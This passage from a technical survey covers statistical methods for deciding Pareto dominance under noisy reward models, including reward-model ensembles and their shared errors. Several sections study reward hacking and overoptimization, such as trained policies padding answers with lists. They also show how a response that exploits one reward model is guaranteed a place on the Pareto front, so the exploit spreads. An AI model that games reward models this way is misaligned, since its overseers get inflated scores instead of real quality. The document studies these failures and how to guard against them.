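Other methods stop evaluating a candidate once it is clear whether it will be selected. Marceau-Caron and Schoenauer (2014), in *Racing Multi-Objective Selection Probabilities*, repeatedly evaluate the candidates, run the selection procedure each time and record how often it selects each one. After t rounds, Hoeffding's inequality puts a candidate's true selection probability within √(ln(2/δ)/(2t)) of the share of rounds in which it was selected, with confidence 1 − δ. They stop evaluating candidates whose bounds are clearly high or low and continue with the rest.

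Racing worked significantly better than a fixed number of repeats in 5 of 15 noisy test cases and slightly worse in 2, but it was very sensitive to the confidence level, which affects the width of the bounds on each candidate's selection rate. At 95% confidence, these bounds are ±0.61 after five rounds, so two candidates' bounds overlap even if the procedure selected one every time and the other never. A race limited to five rounds therefore always uses its whole budget.

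### Pareto set identification

Statisticians have studied a more ambitious version of this problem, called Pareto set identification. The task is to find the whole front with as few samples as possible while keeping the probability of a wrong answer below a chosen δ. Each sample of a candidate gives a noisy score on every criterion. The theory comes from research on bandits, problems where a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards.

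The method by Kone, Jourdan and Kaufmann (2024), in *Pareto Set Identification With Posterior Sampling*, requires the covariance matrix of the noise, Σ, which contains the variance on each criterion and the covariances between criteria. In the basic version, each round works like this:

1. Calculate each candidate's average scores and the front of these averages.
2. Randomly draw alternative sets of true means that are plausible given the samples so far. The draws spread further for candidates with fewer samples, and Σ determines which criteria tend to move together.
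3. If a large number of draws all have the same front as the averages, stop and return it. With the settings from the experiments and δ = 5%, this takes about 200 draws after 1,000 samples.
4. Otherwise, take a draw with a different front, and shift sampling towards the candidates whose samples would best distinguish that alternative from the current estimate.

The covariance enters step 4 through the formula

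evidence per sample of candidate i = (μ̂_i − λ_i)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ̂_i − λ_i),

where μ̂_i contains the candidate's average scores and λ_i its means in the alternative. This measures how far apart the two are relative to the noise. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 on both criteria and correlation ρ, and the alternative is that both of a candidate's true means are higher than estimated by an amount x. The evidence per sample is then 2x²/(1 + ρ). With ρ = −0.5 it is twice as large as with ρ = 0, because noise that pushes the two scores in opposite directions rarely makes both too low at once. If the alternative has one mean higher by x and the other lower by x, the evidence is 2x²/(1 − ρ), and negative correlation makes it harder to rule out.

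In an experiment with five candidates and two criteria, strong negative correlation reduced the number of samples needed by up to a factor of three. Kone and colleagues attribute this reduction to the particular set of candidates, so it may not hold for other sets. Methods that ignore the correlation needed the same number of samples whatever its value.

In a simulation based on a trial of 20 Covid-19 vaccine strategies with three measures of immune response, the method needed an average of 20,456 samples at δ = 10%, about 1,000 per strategy. The algorithm from *Sequential Learning of the Pareto Front for Multi-objective Bandits* (2025) needed 17,909 on the same problem, but it takes much longer to run and has no efficient version for correlated criteria. Collecting that many samples might be practical when comparing a few policies with automatic scores, but it would be very expensive if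 every sample were a human rating. The guarantee also assumes that the covariance Σ is known, and Kone and colleagues leave the case where it is unknown to future work.

*Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback* (Kone, Kaufmann and Richert, 2025) presents a related method for finding the front among candidates that meet fixed requirements, such as a minimum score on each criterion. The method needs far fewer samples than first finding all the acceptable candidates and then the front among them. A minimum harmlessness score could keep candidates like D in the earlier example off the front.

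### Comparing whole distributions

Most of the rules above compare average scores, but two policies with the same average helpfulness can differ greatly in how often they give terrible answers. *Center-Outward q-Dominance* (van der Laag, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distributions of scores instead.

One proposed ideal is strong first-order stochastic dominance. Distribution X dominates Y if X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's for every utility function that never falls when a score rises. Users can then prefer X without agreeing on how to weigh the criteria or how much risk to accept.

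With several criteria, comparing cumulative probabilities is not enough to show that everyone who prefers higher scores would choose one option over another. Suppose option X scores (0, 1) or (1, 0) with equal probability, and option Y scores (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability. For any pair of thresholds, X is no more likely than Y to have both scores at or below them, so X dominates Y in a weaker sense. But a user who needs both scores to be high would prefer Y, because it scores (1, 1) half of the time and X never does.

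The q-dominance test approximates the strong version from samples:

1. Take n score vectors from each distribution.
2. Match each set of vectors to the same n grid points in a unit ball (a disc, for two criteria), choosing the matching with the smallest total squared distance. Typical vectors end up near the centre and extreme ones near the edge.
3. For each grid point, compare the vector from X with the vector from Y. X dominates Y at level q if its vector is at least as high on every criterion at all the grid points within distance q of the centre.

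Level 0.9 covers roughly the central 90% of each distribution. Dominance at every level implies strong stochastic dominance but is a demanding standard. For example, with one criterion, a normal distribution never dominates another with a different standard deviation, however much higher its mean is, because the two always cross in the tails. The intermediate levels therefore matter in practice.

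Van der Laag and colleagues also give a sample size that controls what they call the Type I error, which here is the chance of missing real dominance. Their theorem assumes that X dominates Y at every level and guarantees that a large enough sample will probably show this. It does not limit the chance of false dominance, so the name is misleading for a developer who worries about that error.

Van der Laag and colleagues compared seven methods for tuning machine-learning systems on 25 problems. On one problem, two methods had almost identical average hypervolumes (0.0400 and 0.0399), but q-dominance gave them clearly different average ranks (1.97 and 3.11). The better-ranked method usually found better solutions but was slightly riskier. In another experiment, they used q-dominance for selection in NSGA-II, with 64 noisy evaluations per candidate. On four of five test problems, NSGA-II then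 converged faster than when it selected by averages. They present these results as illustrations and did not compare their method with a wide range of modern alternatives.

### What replaces repeated scoring

All methods that estimate uncertainty from repeats fail in the same way with a deterministic reward model. Every repeat gives the same score, so the estimated standard error is zero and the probability of dominance is always 0 or 1 (ties aside). The bootstrap rule would never trigger another evaluation, because every error in its pool would be zero. Khosravi and colleagues describe an interval method that re-evaluates candidates until their intervals separate or stop shrinking, and then compares the averages. With a deterministic reward model, this method makes the plain comparison whenever the intervals overlap.

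The uncertainty must therefore come from outside the reward model:

| Method | Use of fresh evaluations | Replacement for a deterministic reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of dominance, archive rules, conjunction test | To estimate standard errors | τ from human ratings or an ensemble |
| Fixed margin | None | A margin set as a multiple of τ |
| Interval dominance | None, if the intervals are known | An interval for each difference, based on τ |
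| Bootstrap resampling | To estimate errors and settle close cases | Errors from human-rated pairs, and new human ratings for close cases |
| Pareto set identification | At every step | Human ratings as the samples |
| q-dominance | Many per candidate | New responses, if the candidates are policies |

The bootstrap works well for testing dominance. For each rated pair, a developer can subtract the human score difference from the learned one on each criterion and keep the resulting errors together as a set. The developer then draws many of these sets at random, subtracts each from a new pair's observed leads, and counts how often both leads stay positive. This method preserves the correlation between criteria and the shape of the error distribution, including any large overestimates. Mistakes by the raters would make the errors in the learned scores look larger than they are.

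Policies are a special case because each new prompt gives a new score, even from a deterministic reward model. Pareto set identification and q-dominance can therefore use learned scores, but even with many prompts, they will find the Pareto front for the averages or distributions of the learned scores, not the true rewards.

With a τ from human ratings, the conjunction test's 5% error rate holds only for pairs like the rated ones.

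### The cost of leaving pairs undecided

Stricter rules make fewer mistakes but leave many more pairs undecided. Suppose a pipeline compares 1,000 pairs on two criteria, and the true differences and errors are all independent and normal with standard deviation τ. One candidate then truly dominates the other in about 500 pairs.

| Lead required on both criteria | Pairs decided | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
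| Any | 500 | 281 | 219 |
| τ | 115 | 89 | 26 |
| 1.645τ (conjunction test at 5%) | 30 | 26 | 4 |

The plain comparison is wrong in 44% of the pairs it decides, mostly because it labels trade-offs as dominance. The conjunction test reduces this to about 12%, but it finds only 26 of the 500 true cases of dominance. Its error share is above 5% because the 5% limit applies to how often false claims pass the test, not to the share of passing claims that are false.

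This tradeoff may be worthwhile if the pipeline builds preference pairs and responses take little compute to generate. It would need more than ten times as many pairs to get as many correct ones as the plain comparison, but the training data would be much cleaner. The remaining pairs would mostly have large differences, though, so the model might learn little from them about close decisions.

Undecided pairs are a bigger problem when a pipeline ranks a whole group. Strict tests treat these pairs as incomparable, which puts more candidates on the front. If all candidates in a ParetoPO group had rank 1, the weighted sum of the same uncertain scores would determine every difference between their advantages. In POCA, a very strict test would put every image on both the best and worst fronts, so the selection would have no effect.

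Limbourg therefore recommends certain intervals and strong dominance for the archive, because wrongly deleting a good candidate is a lasting loss. Limbourg recommends uncertain dominance and weak dominance for choosing the parents of new candidates, because a search needs frequent decisions and can recover from some bad ones. Limbourg tested the choice of parents on the design of a cheap and reliable technical system with uncertain component failure rates. Over 100 runs with each rule, the looser rule reached a median hypervolume of 1.52 at the lower ends of the intervals and 3.42 at the upper ends, compared with 1.36 and 3.05 for the strict rule.

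By analogy, a developer might accept more errors in individual training steps than in the choice of a policy to release. But Limbourg measured success with the same uncertain intervals that guided the search, so the experiment does not show that the looser rule found truly better designs. A search can also recover more easily from scattered mistakes than from repeated ones, such as when a reward model overrates the same kind of response at every step.

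## Using reward-model ensembles to estimate the uncertainty

A τ from human ratings is one number for a whole criterion, so it cannot show that a reward model is less reliable on one pair of candidates than on another. A reward-model ensemble gives a separate estimate for each pair without new ratings. The developer trains several reward models for the same criterion and checks how closely their scores agree. If they disagree, the score depends partly on randomness in training, and some of the models must be wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret because all the models can make the same mistake.

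### Building an ensemble for each criterion

A comparison on helpfulness and harmlessness needs two ensembles, one for each criterion. The members of an ensemble usually have the same design and training data and differ only in the random numbers used in training.

The most thorough method is to vary the pretraining seed, which sets a language model's starting parameters and the sample of text it first learns from. This takes a lot of compute because every ensemble member needs its own pretraining run. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and made five reward models per task from each one.

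Varying only the fine-tuning seed takes much less compute, because all the members start from the same pretrained model. The seed changes the initial weights of the new final layer and the order of the preference data. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) built five-member ensembles this way in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained every member on all the data, because reward models trained on less data perform worse.

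The approach that needs the least compute is to freeze one language model and train several small output networks, or heads, on its internal representation of the text. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, uses 20 such heads. It can also penalise each head for moving far from its random starting point, so that the heads do not all converge on the same solution. A more flexible version gives each ensemble member its own adapter, a small set of trainable parameters that modifies all the layers of the shared model.

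Ensemble members that have more in common are likely to share more mistakes. If several heads use the same frozen model and it misrepresents a response, they all receive the same faulty input. Eisenstein and colleagues found that pretraining matters too. At their largest model size, all 25 reward models for summaries of Reddit posts had similar accuracy on held-out human choices (71.4% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points). When two of these models picked the best of 16 summaries, they made the same choice 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% if they did not.

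### Comparing members on score differences

The simplest ways to combine the members' scores are to take their mean, median or minimum. Another way is to subtract a penalty for disagreement from the mean. Coste and colleagues subtract a multiple of the variance, while Eisenstein and colleagues subtract the standard deviation.

Each member also has its own arbitrary constant for each prompt, the C(x) described earlier. Scores from different members can therefore vary widely even when the members agree about every comparison. In this invented example, five members score two responses to the same prompt:

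| Member | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A − B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Across the ensemble, each response's scores have a standard deviation of 0.58. The intervals within two standard deviations of the mean are −0.56 to 1.76 for A and −0.86 to 1.46 for B. These intervals mostly overlap, yet every member scores A exactly 0.3 higher than B.

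*RewardUQ* uses separate intervals of this kind and counts a preference as confident only if the intervals do not overlap. It also computes the range of plausible preference probabilities from the largest and smallest gaps between the intervals. In this example, the probability that people prefer A would range from 12% to 93%, although each member's estimate is 57%.

The minimum has a different problem: it depends on member 4 alone, because that member gives both responses their lowest score. If member 4 had scored B at −0.2, the minimum would favour B even though the other four members favour A. An arbitrary constant would, in effect, have reduced the ensemble to a single reward model. The median can have a similar problem, but the mean can't, because averaging the constants shifts both responses' scores by the same amount. Eisenstein and colleagues use the extra training term described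 earlier to make the minimum and median meaningful.

Even with sensible constants, a penalty on individual scores can create false dominance. Suppose A's scores are as in the table, and a rival's scores average 0.5 with a variance of 0.02. If the penalty is half the variance, A's score falls from 0.60 to 0.43 and the rival's falls to 0.49. The rival now leads only because the members disagree more about A, which is not evidence that the rival is better. The penalty makes sense in reinforcement learning, where it discourages the policy from producing responses that the reward models cannot score reliably.

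When comparing two candidates for dominance, it is better to subtract their scores within each ensemble member first, then calculate the mean and spread of the differences. If the mean difference is small compared with its uncertainty, the pair stays undecided. A stricter rule, which treats the members as extra criteria, would require every member to score the same candidate higher.

### The error that all members share

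The ensemble's spread measures only the errors on which the members differ. Suppose member m's score difference on one criterion is

d_m = δ + e_m,

where δ is the true difference. The errors e_m have mean zero and standard deviation σ, and any two of them have correlation r. They can be written as

e_m = u + v_m,

where u is an error that every member shares, with variance rσ², and v_m is specific to one member, with variance (1 − r)σ².

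Averaging M members leaves u unchanged and divides the variance of the other part by M. The variance of the error in the mean is therefore

σ²(r + (1 − r)/M).

Disagreement among ensemble members gives no information about u, because u shifts every member's difference by the same amount. The sample variance of the members' differences is therefore only (1 − r)σ² on average. Dividing it by M, as one would for independent measurements, gives an apparent variance of (1 − r)σ²/M for the mean.

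With five members and r = 0.6, the true standard error is σ√0.68, or 0.82σ, while the apparent one is σ√0.08, or 0.28σ. A 5% test requires a lead of 1.645 apparent standard errors, or 0.47σ, which is only 0.56 of a true standard error. If two candidates are equally good on the criterion, the test will therefore wrongly rank the first one higher about 29% of the time.

Adding members to the ensemble makes the test less reliable, because the apparent standard error shrinks towards zero while the true one cannot fall below σ√r. The table shows how often a nominal 5% test rates the first of two equal candidates as better, assuming the spread is known exactly.

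| Correlation between members' errors | 5 members | 20 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 18% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 45% |

With a very large ensemble, the rate approaches 50%, the same as for comparing the means without a test. The larger ensemble has a slightly more accurate mean, but its apparent precision improves much faster than its accuracy.

In practice the spread itself is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%. A t-test allows for this by requiring a larger lead, but its error rate is still 25% with r = 0.6. A cruder precaution is to use the members' standard deviation without dividing by √M, which lowers the error rate to about 10% and stops extra members from raising it.

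The value of 0.6 is an assumption, but the agreement rates from Eisenstein and colleagues allow a rough check. When their largest reward models compared two summaries, ensemble members from different pretraining runs agreed 78% of the time, and members from the same run agreed 86% of the time. For normally distributed differences, these rates correspond to correlations of 0.77 and 0.90 between the members' learned reward differences. Part of that correlation is expected, because accurate models should agree.

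The models' accuracy indicates how large the legitimate part is. If their true accuracy is 71.4%, the rate at which they agree with human choices, the remaining error correlation r is about 0.63 for different pretraining runs and 0.84 for a shared one. But humans also make mistakes, so the true accuracy may be higher. At 80%, r would fall to 0.34 and 0.72. Across these values of r, the nominal 5% test with five members would be wrong for 19% to 30% of equal pairs with separate pretraining and 33% to 38% with shared pretraining. These figures combine results from different sets of summaries, so they show only that a correlation around 0.6 is plausible.

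### Two experiments with different conclusions

Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. ran the foundational experiments on reward-model ensembles for language models within a few months of each other. Both found that ensembles worked better than single reward models, but they disagreed about how much of the overoptimization problem ensembles solve.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They treated its scores as the true scores and used it to label preference data for training much smaller reward models. They used ensembles of five small models to choose the best of up to 12,500 responses, and to train a 1.4-billion-parameter language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. They also repeated the experiment with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement between people.

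Overoptimization occurs when further selection or training keeps raising the learned score but lowers the true one. In best-of-N experiments, using the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing variance among its scores prevented overoptimization. Using the mean score did not when a quarter of the labels were flipped. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles raised the final true score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones.

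Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Using the members' minimum score or penalising their variance reduced it, but preventing it also required a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final true score. With flipped labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximised their mean score, but by only about 20% when it also penalised the variance. Performance improved noticeably between three and four members, but little between four and five.

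Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue. For a third task, writing news summaries that fit the source, they trained on labels for factual consistency. They evaluated the results with a larger reward model trained on the same data and a general language model not trained on them.

Reward-model ensembles helped, especially when their members had different pretraining seeds. In a test where the largest reward models selected the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the larger evaluator rated the selected summary higher than one from the starting policy in 90.0% of cases for an ensemble with different pretraining seeds, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining, and 85.3% for a single model. Among the rules for combining scores, the mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was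 generally worse. The more conservative rules did slightly better than the mean only with smaller models on the Reddit task.

The limits were clearer in reinforcement learning. The table shows the evaluator's scores for dialogue policies trained with the smallest reward models, using the mean for the ensembles.

| Reward used in training | Weakest penalty for leaving the starting model | Best score at any penalty |
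|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | −0.35 | 1.43 |
| Ensemble, shared pretraining | 0.04 | 1.50 |
| Ensemble, separate pretraining | 1.22 | 1.75 |

Separate pretraining prevented most of the collapse, but the policy still scored lower than it did with a stronger penalty.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for features that became much more common in the policies' responses after training. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected dialogue responses contained lists. After training, the share was about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members. Reddit summaries doubled in length and contained longer passages copied from the posts. News summaries, which the reward models scored only for factual consistency, became shorter and left out numbers. The ensemble members shared the tendency in each case, so penalizing their disagreement would have done little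 to stop it.

The source of the labels probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Randomly flipped labels do not consistently favour lists or long answers, so the ensemble members are less likely to make the same mistake. Human preferences can contain consistent patterns that every member learns, such as the slight preference for longer summaries in the Reddit data. Coste and colleagues also treated the large reward model's scores as correct by definition, so their experiment could not detect errors that the large model shared with the smaller ones.

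Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy close to convergence for each penalty strength. They argue that tracking scores during training, as Coste and colleagues did, can include policies that have not yet fully exploited the reward.

Ensembles seem useful against errors that vary between members, but they do not eliminate overoptimization for human preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues link this failure to ensembles' known tendency to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data. Reinforcement learning moves a policy's responses away from that data.

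### Newer ways to estimate and use uncertainty

More recent work offers alternatives to full ensembles that take less compute. *RewardUQ* compares ensembles of heads and adapters with two other methods. One repeats the scoring 20 times, using dropout to switch off random parts of the model's internal representation. The other, a Bayesian linear head, replaces the final layer's weights with a probability distribution over plausible weights.

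None of the four methods was consistently best on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The Bayesian head did best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it after training on one of the three datasets. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods that kept the language model frozen worked much better when that model had already been fine-tuned as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

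The calibration measure counts an error only when people's actual preference rate falls outside the predicted interval, so a method can score well by making its intervals very wide. Separate intervals for the two responses tend to be too wide because they ignore errors that cancel when the responses are compared. Errors shared by the ensemble's members, however, make its spread too narrow. These two faults could offset each other and produce a good calibration result.

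The Bayesian head can easily provide the uncertainty of a difference instead. If z is the model's internal representation of a response, *RewardUQ* gives the uncertainty of its score as

√(zᵀH⁻¹z),

where H summarises the differences between the two responses in each training pair. Features that belong only to the prompt largely cancel from those differences, so H contains little information about them and the uncertainty of an individual score can be large. For two responses to the same prompt, the corresponding formula is

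√((z_a − z_b)ᵀH⁻¹(z_a − z_b)).

The prompt's features largely cancel here too. The formula still assumes the frozen representation is adequate, so it does not account for errors in that representation.

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with identical settings and found that they gave widely varying scores to the same response. Some of that variation may come from the arbitrary constants in the models' scores, which would not affect comparisons. They then tested a version of PPO in which the penalty for moving away from the starting policy grew with the variance between the models' scores.

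They trained 80 policies with each method, starting from GPT-2, a small, old language model. A larger reward model scored 29% of the policies trained with ordinary PPO below the starting policy, compared with 5% of those trained with the variance-dependent penalty. Average scores were similar, so the main benefit was fewer bad runs. The accompanying theory assumes that errors on different responses are independent, which rules out a shared bias, such as a preference for lists.

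Hahami and colleagues explain how the common combination rules are related. They treat a response's reward r as a random variable and replace it with the pessimistic value

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

The constant β sets the degree of pessimism: r̃ approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β approaches zero. If the rewards are normally distributed with mean μ and variance s², the formula becomes μ − s²/(2β), which is the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues with a multiplier of 1/(2β).

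For response A in the earlier table, the exact formula with β = 1 gives a pessimistic score of 0.45, compared with a mean of 0.60. The normal approximation gives 0.43. With β = 0.1, the exact formula gives −0.14, but the approximation gives −1.08, far below the lowest member's score of −0.3. A strong variance penalty can therefore push the pessimistic score below every ensemble member's score.

Hahami and colleagues also suggest that the mean is nearly optimal if training keeps the policy close to its starting point, while the minimum suits cases where the reward model could be badly wrong in some direction. Their account is theoretical and includes no new training experiments. Its distribution also has to include the error the ensemble members share, using some other source, because a distribution built only from the members' scores does not capture it.

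*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates uncertainty from held-out ratings instead of an ensemble. Its reward model predicts a range for each response's rating. Pan and colleagues set aside 20% of the training data and use it to adjust the ranges so that about 90% of the held-out ratings fall inside them. Unlike disagreement within an ensemble, held-out ratings can reveal errors that every ensemble member would share. However, this coverage is guaranteed only for responses like those in the held-out data, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that training the policy may break the guarantee.

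They propose using the ranges in GRPO. Each response's advantage gets the weight

S / (S + N_i),

where N_i is the noise variance that they calculate from the width of response i's range. S is the variance of the group's scores minus the average noise variance. A response with a very uncertain score therefore has less influence on training. If the errors are normal, their conversion makes N_i four times too large, because it uses the full width of the range where half the width would be correct.

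A group of four responses to a request for a brief tip illustrates the problem. A good, concise answer scores 8, and a rambling one gets a spurious 20. The group's mean is 9, so ordinary GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the rambling one +1.66. If the noise variance is 100 for the rambling answer and 1 for each of the others (invented values), the new formula reduces the rambling answer's advantage to about +0.40. But the good answer's advantage also falls slightly, to −0.22, because the spurious score still counts in full towards the group's mean.

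Pan and colleagues say in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they report experiments only on how well it predicts ratings. On the half of HelpSteer's test responses with the least estimated uncertainty, its scores explained 54% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 40% for an ordinary ensemble. A model without uncertainty estimates explained 36% on randomly chosen responses. They leave a broader evaluation of reinforcement learning to future work.

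### Do different kinds of judge make different mistakes?

If members with the same design share too many errors, combining different designs is a natural remedy. Rao and Callison-Burch provide a good test. They compared three ordinary language-model judges, which reason before they answer, with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model assigns probabilities to a fixed list of permitted answers and writes no explanation.

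For each decision model, they took its 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with graded ratings and checked whether the language-model judges had given the same wrong answer. For comparison, they calculated how often each judge gave that answer to other items with the same criterion and human label.

| Decision model | Its confident errors repeated by language-model judges | Expected if errors were independent |
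|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

Replacing the language-model judges with more expensive models from the same companies lowered the rates only to 94.8% and 79.8%. The Decider's errors on a set of learner essays were an exception, since the other judges repeated them no more often than expected. However, the other judges were still wrong about every one of those ratings, often by an even larger margin.

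Some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible. In the datasets with several human raters, the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Shared training data could also contribute, since the Decider's training set includes examples labelled by an OpenAI model related to one of the judges. The study cannot separate these explanations. An ensemble that took the median verdict of several judges was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

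Rao and Callison-Burch also cite *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which found highly correlated errors among larger and more accurate models, even from different providers. Agreement between models from several companies is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A developer should estimate r for a mixed ensemble too, rather than assume it is low because the designs differ.

### Using an ensemble to decide dominance

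Coste et al., Eisenstein et al., Banerjee et al., Pan et al. and *RewardUQ* all tested one reward at a time, although several repeated their tests on other datasets. The theory of Hahami et al. also covers a single reward. Rao and Callison-Burch used several criteria, but they measured accuracy on each judgement and did not test whether one candidate dominated another. None of these studies measured how often an ensemble prevents false dominance or hides real dominance.

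The single-reward results still suggest a method. A developer can use the ensemble to estimate the error that varies between members, and human ratings to estimate the error that they share:

1. On a set of human-rated pairs, estimate τ for the ensemble's mean score in the way described earlier for a single reward model.
2. For each of these pairs, calculate the variance of the members' score differences and divide it by M. Use the same units as for τ.
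3. Subtract the average of these values from τ². The remainder estimates the shared variance.
4. For a new pair, divide the variance of the members' differences by M, add the shared variance, and take the square root. This is the standard error for the dominance test.

In an invented example, all five ensemble members prefer response a to response b on both criteria, and the rated pairs give a shared variance of 0.09 for each criterion.

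| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Members' differences | 0.9, 0.5, 0.7, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.35, 0.2, 0.05 |
| Mean difference | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Standard error from disagreement alone | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Ratio of mean to standard error | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Standard error with shared variance | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Ratio of mean to standard error | 1.9 | 0.7 |

If the variance includes only ensemble disagreement, *a* easily passes the conjunction test at the 5% level, which requires a ratio above 1.645 on both criteria. If it also includes the shared variance, *a* still passes on helpfulness but fails on harmlessness, so the pair is undecided.

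Adding the shared variance is safer than multiplying the apparent standard error by a fixed factor. In the earlier table, every ensemble member scored A exactly 0.3 higher than B, so the apparent standard error was zero, and multiplying it by any factor would leave it at zero. Adding a shared variance of 0.09 raises the standard error to 0.3. A's lead is then only one standard error, which is not significant at the 5% level.

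Ignoring the shared error matters most when one criterion is close. Suppose a is far more helpful than b and exactly as harmless, with five ensemble members and r = 0.6. A conjunction test that ignores the shared error at a nominal 5% level accepts a's dominance about 29% of the time, which is wrong under the test's strict standard. If b is more harmless by one true standard error, the test still accepts a's dominance about 6% of the time. Using the correct standard error reduces this to 0.4%.

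An ensemble can also show how errors correlate between criteria, but only for errors that vary from member to member. If each helpfulness member is matched with a harmlessness member, for example as two heads on the same pretrained model, a developer can check whether their deviations from the two ensemble means move together. If every member of both ensembles overrates confident answers, the deviations will not reveal this shared error, but a developer can detect it in the residuals from human-rated pairs, provided that different people rate the two criteria.

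Both the shared variance and these residuals have to be re-estimated from new ratings as training changes the policy. In the dialogue experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, the original preference data contained mostly responses without lists, so a shared variance estimated from it would probably have been too small for the trained policy's responses.

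## Whether selection favours candidates that exploit one reward model

A candidate exploits a reward model when it scores high because of the model's error rather than its own quality. Dominance offers some protection against this when a pipeline uses it to build preference pairs, since a response with an inflated helpfulness score must also score at least as well as the other response on harmlessness to be preferred. But a pipeline that keeps the non-dominated front always keeps the candidate with the highest score from any one model, even if error inflated that score.

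### The top scorer is always on the front

Suppose candidate a alone has the highest score on criterion k. To dominate a, another candidate would have to score at least as high on every criterion. None does on k, so a is on the Pareto front however low its other scores are. If several candidates tie for the highest score on k, only a candidate in the tie could dominate another in it, so at least one of them is on the front.

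This is how D, the worst of the four candidates in the earlier example, reached the front with a helpfulness score of 1.1. When 16 equally good candidates are compared on two criteria, the front has 3.4 members on average, so a randomly chosen candidate has a 21% chance of being on it. That chance rises to 100% for a candidate that exploits one reward model enough to get the group's highest score from it.

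The sole lowest scorer on any criterion is on the worst front, by the same argument with the signs reversed. An image that is the sole highest scorer on one criterion and the sole lowest on another is therefore on both the best and worst fronts, and POCA trains on both.

If a pipeline reinforces the members of the front, an exploit can spread. Suppose some of the 16 candidates use a trick that lifts their helpfulness scores above everyone else's. The trick may be free, meaning that it does not affect harmlessness, or costly, meaning that it pushes their harmlessness scores below everyone else's. If the scores are otherwise random, the harmonic numbers from the earlier section give the trick's average share of the front:

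| Candidates using the trick | Share of the group | Share of the front, free trick | Share of the front, costly trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 30% | 23% |
| 4 | 25% | 62% | 40% |
| 8 | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 12 | 75% | 92% | 60% |

Candidates with a trick that raises one reward score without lowering the others always make up a larger share of the Pareto front than of the group, so the trick would keep spreading. A trick that lowers another score also spreads at first, because candidates without it cannot dominate candidates with it. It stops spreading when half of the group has it, at which point the front contains equal numbers of candidates with and without it. So even a trick that makes responses the most harmful in the group could end up in about half of them. This model is simplified, and real pipelines don't reinforce every member of the front equally.

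### Crowding distance and ensemble members

NSGA-II also favours extreme candidates. When a front has more members than there are places left, the algorithm keeps those with the largest crowding distance. Deb and colleagues introduced this measure to keep the surviving candidates spread out. For each criterion, the algorithm sorts the front by score and gives the candidates with the highest and lowest scores an infinite distance. Every other candidate gets the gap between its two neighbours' scores, divided by the range of scores on that criterion. A candidate's crowding distance is the sum of these values over all criteria.

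In the earlier example, the learned front was B (0.7, 0.6), C (0.4, 0.8) and D (1.1, 0.1). C and D have the extreme scores on both criteria, so their crowding distances are infinite. B's crowding distance is (1.1 − 0.4)/0.7 + (0.8 − 0.1)/0.7 = 2. If only two places are left, NSGA-II keeps C and D and drops B, even though B is truly better than D on both criteria. NSGA-II also uses this rule to choose parents when two candidates from the same front compete, so D would also tend to have more offspring. If the offspring resemble D, a deterministic reward model will probably overrate them too.

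Treating the members of a reward-model ensemble as separate criteria has a similar effect. With five helpfulness models and five harmlessness models, the top scorer on any of the ten is guaranteed a place on the front. If a response exploits one helpfulness model to gain 5 points and gains nothing from the others, the ensemble's mean rises by only 1 point, which might not be enough to reach the front. When each model is a separate criterion, the 5-point gain could be enough by itself. Extra criteria make it harder to show that one candidate dominates another, which is useful when building pairs but lets more bad candidates onto a front.

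### Preference pairs are harder to exploit

Building preference pairs from dominance makes it harder for a response to win by exploiting one reward model. Response a cannot dominate a rival with a higher harmlessness score, however much the helpfulness model overrates a. Exploiting one model can still do two kinds of damage.

An inflated score from one reward model can keep a bad response out of the training pairs. With correct scores, A, B and C each dominate D, which gives three pairs that teach the model to avoid responses like D. With D's inflated helpfulness score, all three pairs disappear. No pair wrongly prefers D, but the model no longer learns that D is bad.

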